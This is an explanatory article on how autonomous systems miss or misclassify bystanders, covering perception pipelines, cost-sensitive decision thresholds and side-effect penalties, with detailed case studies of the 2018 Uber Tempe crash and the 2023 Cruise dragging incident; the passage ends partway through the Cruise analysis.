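# When machines fail to recognise bystanders as people, or mistake objects for them

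## What it means for a machine to miss a bystander

A bystander is a person, or another being with its own aims, whom a machine's actions affect but who is neither its user nor its target. Examples include a pedestrian in front of a driverless car, a worker walking past a robot arm, and a stranger whose files a program deletes while doing a job for someone else. An agent chooses actions in pursuit of goals, while an object moves only when other things move it. A pedestrian is an agent and a plastic bag drifting over the road is an object, but both move, and at a distance they may produce similar sensor readings.

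A machine that is supposed to spare bystanders has to recognise them first. It misses a person when it does not detect a real bystander or does not classify them as a person, which engineers call a false negative. It raises a false alarm, or false positive, when it treats an object, an image or sensor noise as a person, an agent or an obstacle that needs care. The easiest ways to reduce one of these errors increase the other.

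### From sensor reading to brake

The process is easiest to see in driving software, because engineers have traditionally built it as a chain of separate steps. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the classical design, in which a perception module finds and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. A prediction module forecasts where they will go over the next several seconds, a planning module picks the car's path, and a control layer turns that path into steering, throttle and braking. A tracking step between detection and prediction links the sightings of an object from one moment to the next.

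Suppose a man carrying a large cardboard box steps out from between two parked vans. The car's cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by bouncing laser light off objects) return readings, and the detection step has to identify some of them as a single object, separate from the vans and the road. If the vans hide most of him, this step may not detect him. Later steps can then do little about him, because each works on the output of the one before.

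Once the software detects an object, it has the object's position and rough size and must classify it. One real system is documented in unusual detail because an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, then examined the design of the car's automated driving system, the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while engaged. According to NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software could label an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It assigned no goal to an object labelled "other", assumed the object would stay where it was, and treated it as a possible obstacle only if it was directly in the car's path.

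A system of this kind can detect a man and measure his distance correctly, but still make no allowance for his next step if it doesn't recognise him as a person. Its predictions of his movement depend on the label it assigns. Unlike a stack of boxes on the kerb, people walk, change their minds and step into roads.

The software next tracks the object, using a record of its past positions to work out its speed and direction. If a man disappears behind a van for a moment, the software may treat him as a new object when he reappears, with no tracking history and therefore no known speed. Uber's software also stopped using an object's earlier positions to work out where it was going whenever it reclassified the object, so uncertainty about what an object was left the software without a record of how it had been moving.

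The software then predicted an object's path from its label and history. In the NTSB's example, if the software had labelled an object in a traffic lane a vehicle, it would generally assign it the goal of travelling along that lane. It assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a pedestrian would cross, but only from their observed speed, and only while it kept detecting them and classifying them as a pedestrian. If it classified a man as a pedestrian one moment and as "other" the next, it would lose the ability to predict that he would cross.

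In the last stage, planning, the software compares the man's predicted path with the car's and steers or brakes if they meet. This stage can fail even when all the earlier ones have worked, for instance if the software waits too long for confirmation before braking hard.

A system misses a person in the strict sense only when it fails at detection or classification. If it fails at a later stage, it has registered somebody and then failed to protect them. In practice these failures overlap, because errors at one stage carry into the next. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent and colleagues, 2025), a survey of perception software for driverless cars, describes detection errors spreading through tracking and prediction, and useful context being lost at each boundary between modules. It also describes newer "end-to-end" systems, with Wayve and NVIDIA as industry examples, that map raw sensor data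 straight to a driving plan. These systems remove the boundaries between modules, along with the explicit labels. A car using one can still fail to respond to a person as a person, but its records may contain no entry, such as "other, static", that an investigator could point to.

### Two errors with different costs

Besides missing objects and raising false alarms, a machine can detect a real object but get its position or speed wrong. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) lists this error alongside missed objects and "ghost" objects that do not exist. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022), which works out how often perception errors should lead to failures of the whole vehicle, sorts these measurement errors by their consequences. It groups those that make a dangerous situation look safe with misses, because the car may not brake when it should. It groups those that make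 a safe situation look dangerous with false alarms, because the car may brake for no reason.

These consequences are hard to put on one scale, and Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026) measure them separately in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*. For a false alarm, they add up the speed the car would lose over the whole time the phantom object lasts. For a missed object, they take the hardest braking the car would have needed at any moment. A phantom slows the car for as long as it lasts, whereas a miss can be harmless for several seconds and then do all its damage in one.

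### The decision threshold

Someone has to decide how probable it must be that a person is in front of a machine before the machine acts as if one is there. That probability is the decision threshold, and it can be calculated with a simple formula.

Let p be the probability that an object is a person, M the cost of acting as if nobody is there when somebody is, and F the cost of a false alarm, say a needless stop. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the car drives on, its expected cost is p × M. If it stops, its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Stopping is the better choice when

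(1 − p) × F ≤ p × M

which rearranges to

p ≥ F / (F + M).

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) is the standard source for this reasoning. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so doubling both leaves it unchanged. When the costs are equal, the threshold is one half and the machine acts on whichever possibility is more likely. When they are unequal, it can be right to act on the less likely one. Elkan's example is a bank that refuses a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

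Hitting a person with a vehicle is far worse than stopping needlessly. If it is 10,000 times as bad, the threshold for stopping is a probability of 1 / (1 + 10,000), or 1 in 10,001, so the car should stop for anything with even a 0.01 per cent chance of being a person.

No real car could run like that. Suppose it passes 1,000 doubtful objects in an hour, such as bushes, bins and shadows, and the software correctly gives each a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a person. That chance is ten times the threshold, so the car stops for every object, once every 3.6 seconds on average. This follows correctly from the formula: about 999 needless stops carry a total penalty of 999, while treating the one real person as a bush carries a penalty of 10,000. The problem is the size of the penalties. A penalty of 1 may be right for a needless stop when such stops are rare, but a car that stops every few seconds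 is useless as transport and likely to be hit from behind. The 10,000 is also too high for most objects, since most people beside a road stay there and driving on does not usually end in a collision.

The consequences of an error also change from place to place. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that where these differ from case to case, each case can have its own threshold. A needless stop does little harm on an empty street, but on a motorway with a lorry close behind, it might kill someone, and F is then no longer small next to M.

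The formula assumes that p is correct, but a classifier's estimate of it may be wrong. *Sample Complexity and Decision-Theoretic Guarantees for Bayesian Model Averaging over Decision Trees* (2026) gives an example from medical screening in which a miss counts as twice as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is one third. One group of patients has a true probability of disease of 0.40, which is above the threshold. An overconfident model, one that pushes its estimates too far towards 0 or 1, gives the same group 0.229, which is below the threshold, so it misses the patients who have the disease. With a threshold of 1 in 10,001, the estimates must be far more accurate. To check that one in 20,000 of the objects rated at 1 in 20,000 is a person, engineers would need many times 20,000 labelled examples of such objects.

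The probability that a shape is a person also depends on how common people are. Elkan proves a formula for adjusting a probability when the thing being detected is rarer in use than it was in training, provided nothing else has changed. If half the training examples were people and the software gives a shape a 0.5 probability of being a person, then on a road where one candidate in 1,000 is a person, the correct figure for that shape is 0.001. The adjustment is statistically sound, but it also suggests one way software can miss unusual bystanders. If it is built on the assumption that nobody walks along a certain stretch of road, it will discount the evidence for anyone who does.

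Tests by Kaul and colleagues give some idea of what a low threshold does. They ran three detection systems on nuScenes, a public collection of driving scenes, and kept every detection with a confidence score of at least 0.1. That threshold is about a thousand times higher than the 1 in 10,001 the formula would recommend for a person, though a score is not strictly a probability. One system that used lidar alone produced 36,239 false car tracks and missed 3,252 real ones. A system that combined lidar with cameras produced 3,440 false tracks but missed 3,865 real ones, nearly a fifth more. These counts are for cars, not pedestrians, and the two systems are hard to compare because their scores are not on a common scale, so the same threshold is stricter for one than for the other. Even at this much higher threshold, the lidar-only system produced eleven false tracks for every miss.

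Lowering a detector's threshold finds more people but also raises more false alarms. A better detector can improve on both, but its designers still have to set a threshold. They can soften the choice by grading the response, so that the car eases off at a low probability and brakes hard only at a high one. Easing off needlessly does much less harm than stopping needlessly, so the same formula gives it a lower threshold. Designers can also make the car wait and look again. Uber's software used a form of waiting, holding back hard braking for one second after it recognised an emergency. The company told the NTSB it was worried about extreme manoeuvres in response to false alarms. At 45 miles an hour, a car covers about 20 metres in that second.

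### Two errors that look similar

A machine can harm a bystander it has correctly classified as a person, either because it misjudges what they are trying to do or because its objective does not count the harm. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, 2020) gives an example of a missed person and examples close to both of these cases. In South Korea, a robot vacuum cleaner sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor because it mistook the hair for dust. The paper also mentions a driverless car that does not pick up a construction worker's hand gestures; if the car has registered the worker, its failure is in not understanding what he means. Finally, the paper describes a hypothetical car that yields to pedestrians but soaks them by driving through a puddle at full speed, because its designers told it to minimise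 travel time and did not mention splashing.

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask what the machine would do if it were given the right label. A vacuum cleaner that labelled the hair "person" could stop, if its designers had given it a rule about people. The car at the roadworks already has the right label and would still have no way to determine whether to go. The car at the puddle would still drive through it.

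Researchers have mostly proposed remedies for harms that the machine's objective leaves out. A side-effect penalty lowers a machine's reward when it changes its surroundings in ways its task did not call for. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes a way to compute such a penalty automatically, so that the designer need not list every side effect to avoid. An option-preserving penalty is a narrower version that penalises the machine for reducing what other agents could still achieve.

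Protecting others' options avoids the problem of misjudging their aims. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) trained one program to help another by keeping as many future states as possible within the other's reach, without any information about its goals. But they told the helper which agent to help. A penalty for reducing others' options also requires a list of the other agents, or a substitute for one. In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) offer one version that gives each known agent its own weight. A more general version leaves the number of agents open and uses a set of possible value functions, each of which scores how good a situation would be for somebody. Somebody still has to choose the functions in that set, and if none of them reflects a bystander's interests,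 the machine receives no penalty for blocking that person's way.

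## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across North Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system, and it had been driving itself for about 19 minutes. Uber employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over if the software made a mistake.

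Herzberg was crossing a road with a 45 mph limit where there was no crosswalk. The nearest one was 380 feet (116 metres) to the north, and signs on the median directed pedestrians to it. According to the NTSB, the median also had an X-shaped area of brick that looked like a path. The city replaced the brick with rocks after the crash. The city counted 66 pedestrians on that stretch on one day in June 2018, though a musical event nearby probably raised the figure. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. The company trained its operators to expect people crossing mid-block, and operators told investigators that they routinely met such people.

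### The last six seconds

The car carried a lidar unit on its roof, eight radars and cameras facing in every direction. Radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet (107 metres) ahead of the car and 10 feet into the road. The lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. The NTSB worked out the sequence below from data and a sensor playback that Uber supplied.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path | What else happened |
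|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None | Radar estimates her speed |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Stays still | Software treats her as a new object |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stays still | Label changes, so no tracking history |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Car is 243 feet from the point of impact |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between staying still and moving along the left lane | Each change of label discards the history |
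| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stays still | Label changes again |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stays still, partly in the car's lane | Software plans to steer to the right of her |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path | Software recognises an emergency and holds back braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Alarm sounds and software plans a gradual slowdown |
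| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | 39 | | | Impact |

The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph almost entirely because its route included a right turn at the next junction, not because of Herzberg. The software had planned to slow down for the turn 3.6 seconds before impact. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after impact.

According to the NTSB, the system "never classified her as a pedestrian", labelling Herzberg only as a vehicle, a bicycle or "other". Some retellings of the crash wrongly say that the software labelled her a pedestrian at some stage, or recognised her as one too late. The order of the labels differs slightly even within the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which supported the final report. Its text says the system first classified her as "other", but its table shows radar labelling her a vehicle 0.4 seconds earlier.

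Every label after the first came from the lidar. Herzberg first appears in the forward camera's recording about two seconds before impact, starting with her shoes. She was wearing a dark coat, and her bicycle had no side reflectors. The late camera image may be one reason the software never labelled her correctly. The unusual outline of a person walking beside a bicycle may be another, though the NTSB does not draw either connection.

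### How the labels hid her movement

Wrong labels were dangerous because of how Uber's software used them to predict movement. Otherwise they might not have been, since a car should avoid hitting vehicles and bicycles too.

The software discarded an object's tracking history whenever it changed the object's label. It lost Herzberg's history at 5.2, 4.2, 2.6, 1.5 and 1.2 seconds before impact, and several more times between 3.8 and 2.7 seconds. After most of these changes it had a position for her but no speed, and predicted that she would stay where she was. When the label of an object in the road keeps changing, its classification is uncertain, which is a reason for more caution. Uber's design instead discarded the record of her movement, the evidence that depended least on getting the label right.

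When a label lasted a little longer, the software had some tracking history to use, but it also applied the goal that went with the label. For a vehicle or a bicycle in a traffic lane, that goal was generally to travel along the lane. At 3.9 and again at 2.5 seconds before impact, the software therefore predicted that Herzberg would move up the road beside the car, when she was walking across it. It finally detected an emergency at 1.2 seconds, based on the mistaken prediction that she was a bicycle in the car's own lane and would ride along it.

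The assumption that "other" objects stay still was especially harmful 1.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was already partly in the car's lane. The software treated her as a stationary object and planned to pass to the right. She was walking from left to right, so the planned path led towards where she was going. Within 0.3 seconds, the plan no longer worked.

The software classified Herzberg variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian, so the best-known flaw in its design did not affect its predictions for her. That flaw was a rule that assigned no crossing goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Beene and Levin (2019), in *The Self-Driving Uber That Killed a Pedestrian in 2018*, reported that the car "wasn't programmed to recognize and react to jaywalkers".

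The NTSB is not entirely consistent about how the software's failure to identify Herzberg as a pedestrian relates to its failure to expect pedestrians to cross mid-block. When setting out the crash data, it says the system never labelled her a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk and the design did not consider jaywalkers. Taken literally, this means the software used her location as evidence about what she was. In its later analysis, the agency treats the failures as separate. It says the software could identify pedestrians but did not expect them to cross mid-block, and that it failed to identify Herzberg because identifying objects is hard for any such system. The later account fits the design better. Uber's software could predict a mid-block crossing from a pedestrian's speed as long as it kept classifying them as a pedestrian, and this feature would have been useless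 if the software could not classify anyone away from a crosswalk that way.

Herzberg's movement was regular enough to predict without classifying her. The figures below are rough estimates from the NTSB's lane widths and positions, not figures the agency published. She covered about 30 feet between the first detection and the impact, or roughly 5.5 feet a second. At 3.9 seconds before impact she had just entered the lane to the car's left, which is 13.6 feet wide. At her pace she would enter the car's lane about 2.5 seconds later and leave it after about 5 seconds. The car would arrive after 3.9 seconds. A program that extended her path in a straight line would have put her near the middle of the lane when the car arrived, whether it took her for a person, a bicycle or a shopping trolley.

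### One second without braking

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²), about 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, or a jerk (the rate at which braking changes) above 5 metres per second cubed (m/s³). A car limited to a jerk of 5 m/s³ can increase its braking by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needs 1.4 seconds to build up to 7 m/s².

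Because of false alarms, Uber had introduced a one-second delay before hard braking in an emergency, which it called action suppression. During that second the software checked that the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber thus set a higher decision threshold for braking hard than for slowing gently, requiring more evidence, and with good reason, since a needless emergency stop can cause a rear-end crash. Between September 2016 and March 2018, Uber's cars had 37 other crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the Uber car from behind. The NTSB does not say whether any of these followed needless braking, but it accepts that a brief suppression "may be reasonable from a technical perspective" in a system under development.

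The one-second delay was safe only if someone else was ready to brake. Uber relied on the operator to do this, but the software did not warn her when the delay began. It sounded an alarm when the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact.

Another rule then determined how the car responded. If braking within Uber's limits could still prevent the collision, the software braked up to those limits. If not, it sounded the alarm and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to make the collision less severe. The car therefore braked harder for a collision it could just avoid than for one it could not. Concern about false alarms is a poor justification for this, because the software had already spent a second checking the hazard and still classed it as real. The NTSB records Uber's reason for the delay but gives none for this rule.

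### What earlier braking would have done

The recorded speeds and distances allow rough estimates of how much each rule mattered. Like the estimate of Herzberg's path, these do not come from the NTSB. They assume that the brakes respond immediately to the software's commands.

At 3.9 seconds before impact the car was travelling at 44.8 mph, or 20 metres per second, and was 243 feet (74 metres) from the point of impact. If the software had started to brake then, within its own limits, the car would have lost 4.9 metres per second (½ × 5 × 1.4²) and covered about 26 metres in the 1.4 seconds it took braking to build up to 7 m/s². From the remaining 15.1 metres per second, it would have needed another 15.1² ÷ (2 × 7), or about 16 metres, to stop. It would have travelled 42 metres in total and stopped 32 metres short of Herzberg. The software could have waited another second and a half and the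 car would still have stopped in time. The situation did not yet count as an emergency by Uber's definition, and neither action suppression nor the rule about unavoidable collisions would have applied.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 22 metres away and there was much less to gain.

| Braking starts | Limits on braking | Estimated speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 seconds before impact | 7 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ | Stops 32 metres short |
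| 1.5 seconds before impact | 7 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ | About 30 mph |
| 1.2 seconds before impact | 7 m/s², jerk 5 m/s³ | About 35 mph |
| 1.2 seconds before impact | 7 m/s², jerk 20 m/s³ | About 23 mph |
| 1.2 seconds before impact | 7 m/s², reached instantly | About 18 mph |
| What happened | | 39 mph |

Removing action suppression alone would have cut the impact speed by only about 4 mph, although accounts of the crash often emphasise it. The jerk limit was the larger obstacle, because the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking and had only 1.2 seconds. Raising that limit to 20 m/s³, as Uber later did, would alone have cut the impact speed by about 12 mph, as the table shows.

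The car could brake harder than Uber allowed. Stopping before the point of impact from 1.2 seconds away would have taken steady braking of about 0.85 times the acceleration of gravity, and Tempe police found that the car could average 0.92 times on that road. Because brakes take a moment to build up pressure, a car braking at full force might still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly. These figures also leave out her own movement. Braking would have delayed the car's arrival, giving her slightly longer to get clear.

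### The brakes Uber switched off

The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking that could detect pedestrians, cyclists and large animals. Volvo designed it to prevent or soften collisions with people at speeds of up to 43 mph, and the Uber car was travelling at 43.2 mph when its software recognised the emergency. Uber had arranged for the Volvo system to switch off, along with its collision warnings, whenever Uber's automated driving system was on. Uber and Volvo told the NTSB that the two systems could not run together. Their radars used the same frequencies and might misread each other's signals, and the car's brake controller had no way to choose between commands from two systems.

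Volvo later simulated how its own system would have handled the crash, with 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The simulated car warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started to brake 1.4 seconds before impact. Even with no response from the driver, it avoided her in 17 of the 20 versions, because it slowed enough for her to walk out of its way. In the other three it hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo's system started to brake only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software recognised an emergency, so most of the difference between the simulated and real outcomes came from how hard the car braked once it had found the danger.

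In this test, Volvo assessed its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result does not establish whether the system would have recognised a woman in dark clothing pushing a bicycle at night. Thatcham Research, a British organisation, tested that more directly by driving the same model at the same speed on a closed course towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. In earlier tests by Euro NCAP, the European car safety programme, a different Volvo with the same generation of equipment avoided an adult crossing the road at up to 37 mph, slower than the Uber car was going. The evidence supports the NTSB's cautious statement that the factory system might have prevented the crash or at least made it less severe. The agency also concluded that Uber's system was in some respects worse at avoiding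 collisions than the one it replaced.

### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and started again in December 2018. By then it had made four changes to how the software handled people and emergencies:

- It kept an object's past positions when the label changed, and used them to predict where the object would go.
- It treated crossing in the middle of a block as a possible goal for a pedestrian.
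- It no longer held back braking after recognising an emergency. Uber shortened the one-second delay in stages before removing it.
- It braked hard to reduce the severity of a collision even when it could not prevent one.

Uber also left Volvo's emergency braking on, after moving its own radars to a different frequency and agreeing with Volvo which system would take priority when both triggered braking.

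If Uber had needed to suppress braking to keep false alarms down, removing the suppression should have produced more needless hard stops. Uber told the NTSB that it had seen no increase, but it was now testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. A car braking at 7 m/s² stops in about 9 metres from that speed, compared with 29 metres from 45 mph, so the software can wait much longer before deciding whether to brake. Uber's result is therefore weak evidence of how often the new software would have braked needlessly on a road like North Mill Avenue.

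Uber also replayed the crash's sensor data through a September 2018 version of its software. It reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian from 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross, and braked more than 4 seconds before impact. Uber ran this test itself, and according to the NTSB the new version included other changes besides those above, so the replay cannot show which change would have saved her. Because the new software labelled her correctly, the replay also does not show what the car would have done if it had kept classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object in turn.

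### Wrong labels and the lack of a fallback

A correct label would probably have saved Herzberg even under the old rules. If the software had classified her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact and kept that label, it could have built up a history of her movement and predicted from her speed that she would cross. Any change back to "other" would have erased the history and restarted the process.

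She would probably also have survived if the software had handled the wrong labels better. Her path across the road was simple enough to predict with a straight line, and the software had almost four seconds to do so after she entered the next lane. It would have needed to keep her past positions and give them more weight than the assumption that vehicles and bicycles follow their lanes.

Uber could also have had the car slow gently for any object in the road that it could not identify consistently. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the software had called the object a vehicle, then "other", then a vehicle again. If the car had started braking then at 2 m/s², less than a third of its own limit, by a similar rough estimate it would have reached the point of impact nearly a second later, at about 25 mph, and Herzberg would have walked another four feet or so. If it had started slowing when the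 lidar first reported an unknown object, at 5.2 seconds, it would have been down to about 10 mph.

Sensors pick up many objects that they cannot identify, most of them harmless, and a car that slowed for all of them would be tiresome to ride in and awkward to drive behind. But it takes much less evidence of danger to justify easing off than to justify an emergency stop. Uber's design did not include this intermediate response to an unidentified object. The software ignored the object if it was outside the car's path and planned around it if it was inside.

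The NTSB largely agreed about where the fault lay. It described identifying objects as "a challenging task for any ADS" (automated driving system), and argued that a company testing one on public roads should expect such failures and protect people against them. Bruce Landsberg, the agency's vice chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in a separate statement. Three of Uber's four software changes also work however an object is labelled: keeping its tracking history, braking without delay and braking to soften a collision. Misclassification started the sequence, and without it the crash would probably not have happened. But with that many trips along one road, some wrong labels were certain, and the larger failure was that Uber had given its software no safe way to deal with them.

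### The operator and the criminal case

Uber's remaining safeguard was the operator, and she was watching a television programme on her phone. In-car video shows that she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before impact. She last looked down about 6 seconds before impact, just before radar detected Herzberg, and looked up with about one second left. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events during a drive, but its records show no activity at that time.

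The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. In a re-enactment at the same time of night, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothes with a bicycle from 637 feet away. The officer was driving at 5 mph and looking for a pedestrian, which made the task easier than it would have been for a driver at 45 mph. Still, the street was lit, and nothing blocked the operator's view in the last 5.6 seconds before the crash.

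Uber had made the operator more likely to stop watching the road. People are poor at monitoring automation, and research cited by the agency found that they are worse at noticing failures when a system seldom fails, a tendency known as automation complacency. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software in control. Until autumn 2017 Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record events, but it then gave both jobs to a single operator. It had cameras facing the operators but rarely checked the recordings, and the investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed hers before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules and dismissed nine of them.

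According to the NTSB's summary of the investigation, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. The summary lists Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing causes. Other factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. The statement doesn't mention the wrong labels, but the full report includes a separate finding that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from its software's inability to classify Herzberg and predict her path.

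The NTSB's finding of probable cause does not establish legal fault, and its reports cannot be used as evidence in a civil claim for damages. Prosecutors separately charged the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carries a prison sentence of at least one year, according to ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Vasquez had told investigators that Herzberg "came out of nowhere", according to court records cited in FOX 29's *Driver in deadly Tempe Uber crash pleads guilty to endangerment*. On 28 July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Under the plea agreement, the offence would become a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

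## The 2023 Cruise crash in San Francisco and later robotaxi collisions

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran over a woman in San Francisco after another car had struck her. The taxi's software had correctly labelled her a pedestrian and tracked her movements for more than half a minute, whereas Uber's software never labelled Elaine Herzberg a pedestrian. After the other car struck the woman, the taxi lost track of her in the last two seconds before it hit her. It then stopped, started again and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) along the road.

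The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The company hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to examine its dealings with regulators after the crash, and an engineering consultancy, Exponent, to find the technical cause. Cruise (2024) released both reports, after blacking out parts of Exponent's. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and did not guarantee that the data were complete. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, a Carnegie Mellon University paper, Koopman (2024) combined the two reports into one timeline and judged the taxi more harshly than Exponent had.

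### How the software lost her

At 9:29 p.m. the empty taxi was waiting at a red light at Market Street, with a human-driven Nissan in the lane to its left. The taxi's lidar had detected the woman as the taxi approached the junction, 38.3 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a pedestrian and kept her on a single track while she crossed Market Street, waited at the corner and started across the road ahead of the two cars, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. By then the cars' light had turned green.

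The pedestrian crossed the taxi's lane in 2.6 seconds. The taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was in its lane, because its prediction model forecast that she would be clear before it arrived. She did get clear, but oncoming traffic then blocked her way and she stopped in the Nissan's lane, apparently waving to the oncoming drivers. The Nissan's driver hit her without braking and later fled. The times below come from Exponent and from Koopman's timeline.

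| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Taxi's speed (mph) | What happened | What the software registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | 5.5 | She enters the crosswalk | Pedestrian, soon predicted to cross the taxi's lane |
| −4.8 | About 15 | She is in the Nissan's lane | Pedestrian, on a path that meets the Nissan's |
| −2.9 | 17.6 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph | Pedestrian, moving at 2.6 mph |
| −2.0 | About 17.6 | The Nissan is carrying her | Track lost, with label and tracking on and off from here |
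| −0.78 | 18.4 | She lands in the taxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead | Label and tracking on and off |
| −0.3 | About 19 | | Pedestrian, for the last time |
| −0.25 | 19.1 | Software commands braking and steering | Occupied space |
| 0 | 18.6 | Front bumper hits her | Impact on the side of the taxi |
| 0.23 | | Left front wheel runs over her | |
| 1.78 | 0 | Taxi stops | |
| 1.83 | | Taxi starts to pull over | Her legs, briefly, with no label or track |
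| 5.8 | | Wheel rotations no longer match | Fault in the taxi |
| 8.8 | 0 | Taxi stops for good | |

The woman went over the Nissan's bonnet and onto its roof, and stayed in contact with the car for about 1.7 seconds. Cruise blacked out much of the analysis of this period, so the published version doesn't fully explain why the software lost track of her. One likely reason is that trackers usually match a new sighting to a known object by comparing it with the object's predicted position. The software tracked her as walking at 2.6 mph, but the Nissan was carrying her at around 20 mph. After one second she would have been eight or nine metres from her predicted position. A body lying across a car roof also looks very little like a pedestrian.

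Unlike Uber's software, Cruise's treated an obstacle it could not identify as possibly a person. The taxi braked and steered to the right because its sensors showed something in the road ahead, even though the software was no longer tracking a pedestrian there. Koopman counts this among the things that went right, but it made little difference because the taxi had slowed by only half a mile an hour when it hit her.

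### Why the taxi started moving again

After a collision, Cruise's software chose a response based on what the taxi had hit, where on the taxi the impact was and how severe it seemed. For this purpose, it sorted objects into two groups, one for motor vehicles and other large objects and one for people outside vehicles, small objects and anything unclassified. Because a pedestrian and an unknown object got the same treatment, Exponent concluded that the intermittent label did not contribute to what the taxi did after the impact.

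The collision software misjudged where she was. It located impacts using tracking data from the moment before, when the taxi was so close that its lidars could detect little of her except one leg, bent up and out towards the next lane. The resulting track put her beside the taxi, so the software recorded a side impact, although the front bumper had hit her.

After a frontal impact with a person, the software would have triggered an emergency stop. After a side impact, it triggered a milder response called an outermost lane stop, in which the taxi pulls over to the edge of the road, out of traffic. That is reasonable if a cyclist has clipped a door and the taxi is blocking a lane, but in this crash it made the taxi drive forward with a woman underneath.

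The software was wrong to pull over, but even that response should have left the taxi where it was, because stopping in the outermost lane already met the requirement for the manoeuvre. Cruise's digital map had the edge of that lane mislabelled, so the software drove on to find a stopping place. A correct map would probably have prevented the dragging, even if the software had tracked people no better.

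The taxi paused for a twentieth of a second before it moved. Koopman argues that a car that has recently recorded a pedestrian being hit, and has then lost track of that person, should at least need a human's permission before moving again. Cruise's remote assistance staff in Arizona could have given or refused that permission. They connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over, and one of them later described seeing a pedestrian "flung onto hood of AV".

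The taxi's wide-angle left camera also showed her feet and lower legs from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the taxi's movement, and one of the front wheels spun. The mismatch between the wheels' rotations grew until the software diagnosed a malfunction and stopped the taxi. Without that diagnosis, according to Koopman, the taxi might have dragged her up to 100 feet.

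Cruise's software had a safeguard for when it stopped classifying someone as a person, but none for when it lost track of where that person was. Once it had the pedestrian's position wrong, it relied on that position and treated the space under the car as empty.

### Whether earlier braking would have saved her

Exponent's own figures suggest that the taxi could have avoided the collision if its software had reacted when the Nissan hit the woman, although Exponent concluded that the collision "may not have been avoidable" even then. It calculated that, allowing for the delay in the brakes, the taxi needed to start braking at least 0.78 seconds before it hit her to stop in time. The Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the taxi was then about 23 metres from the point where it hit her, and it needed less than 7 metres to stop.

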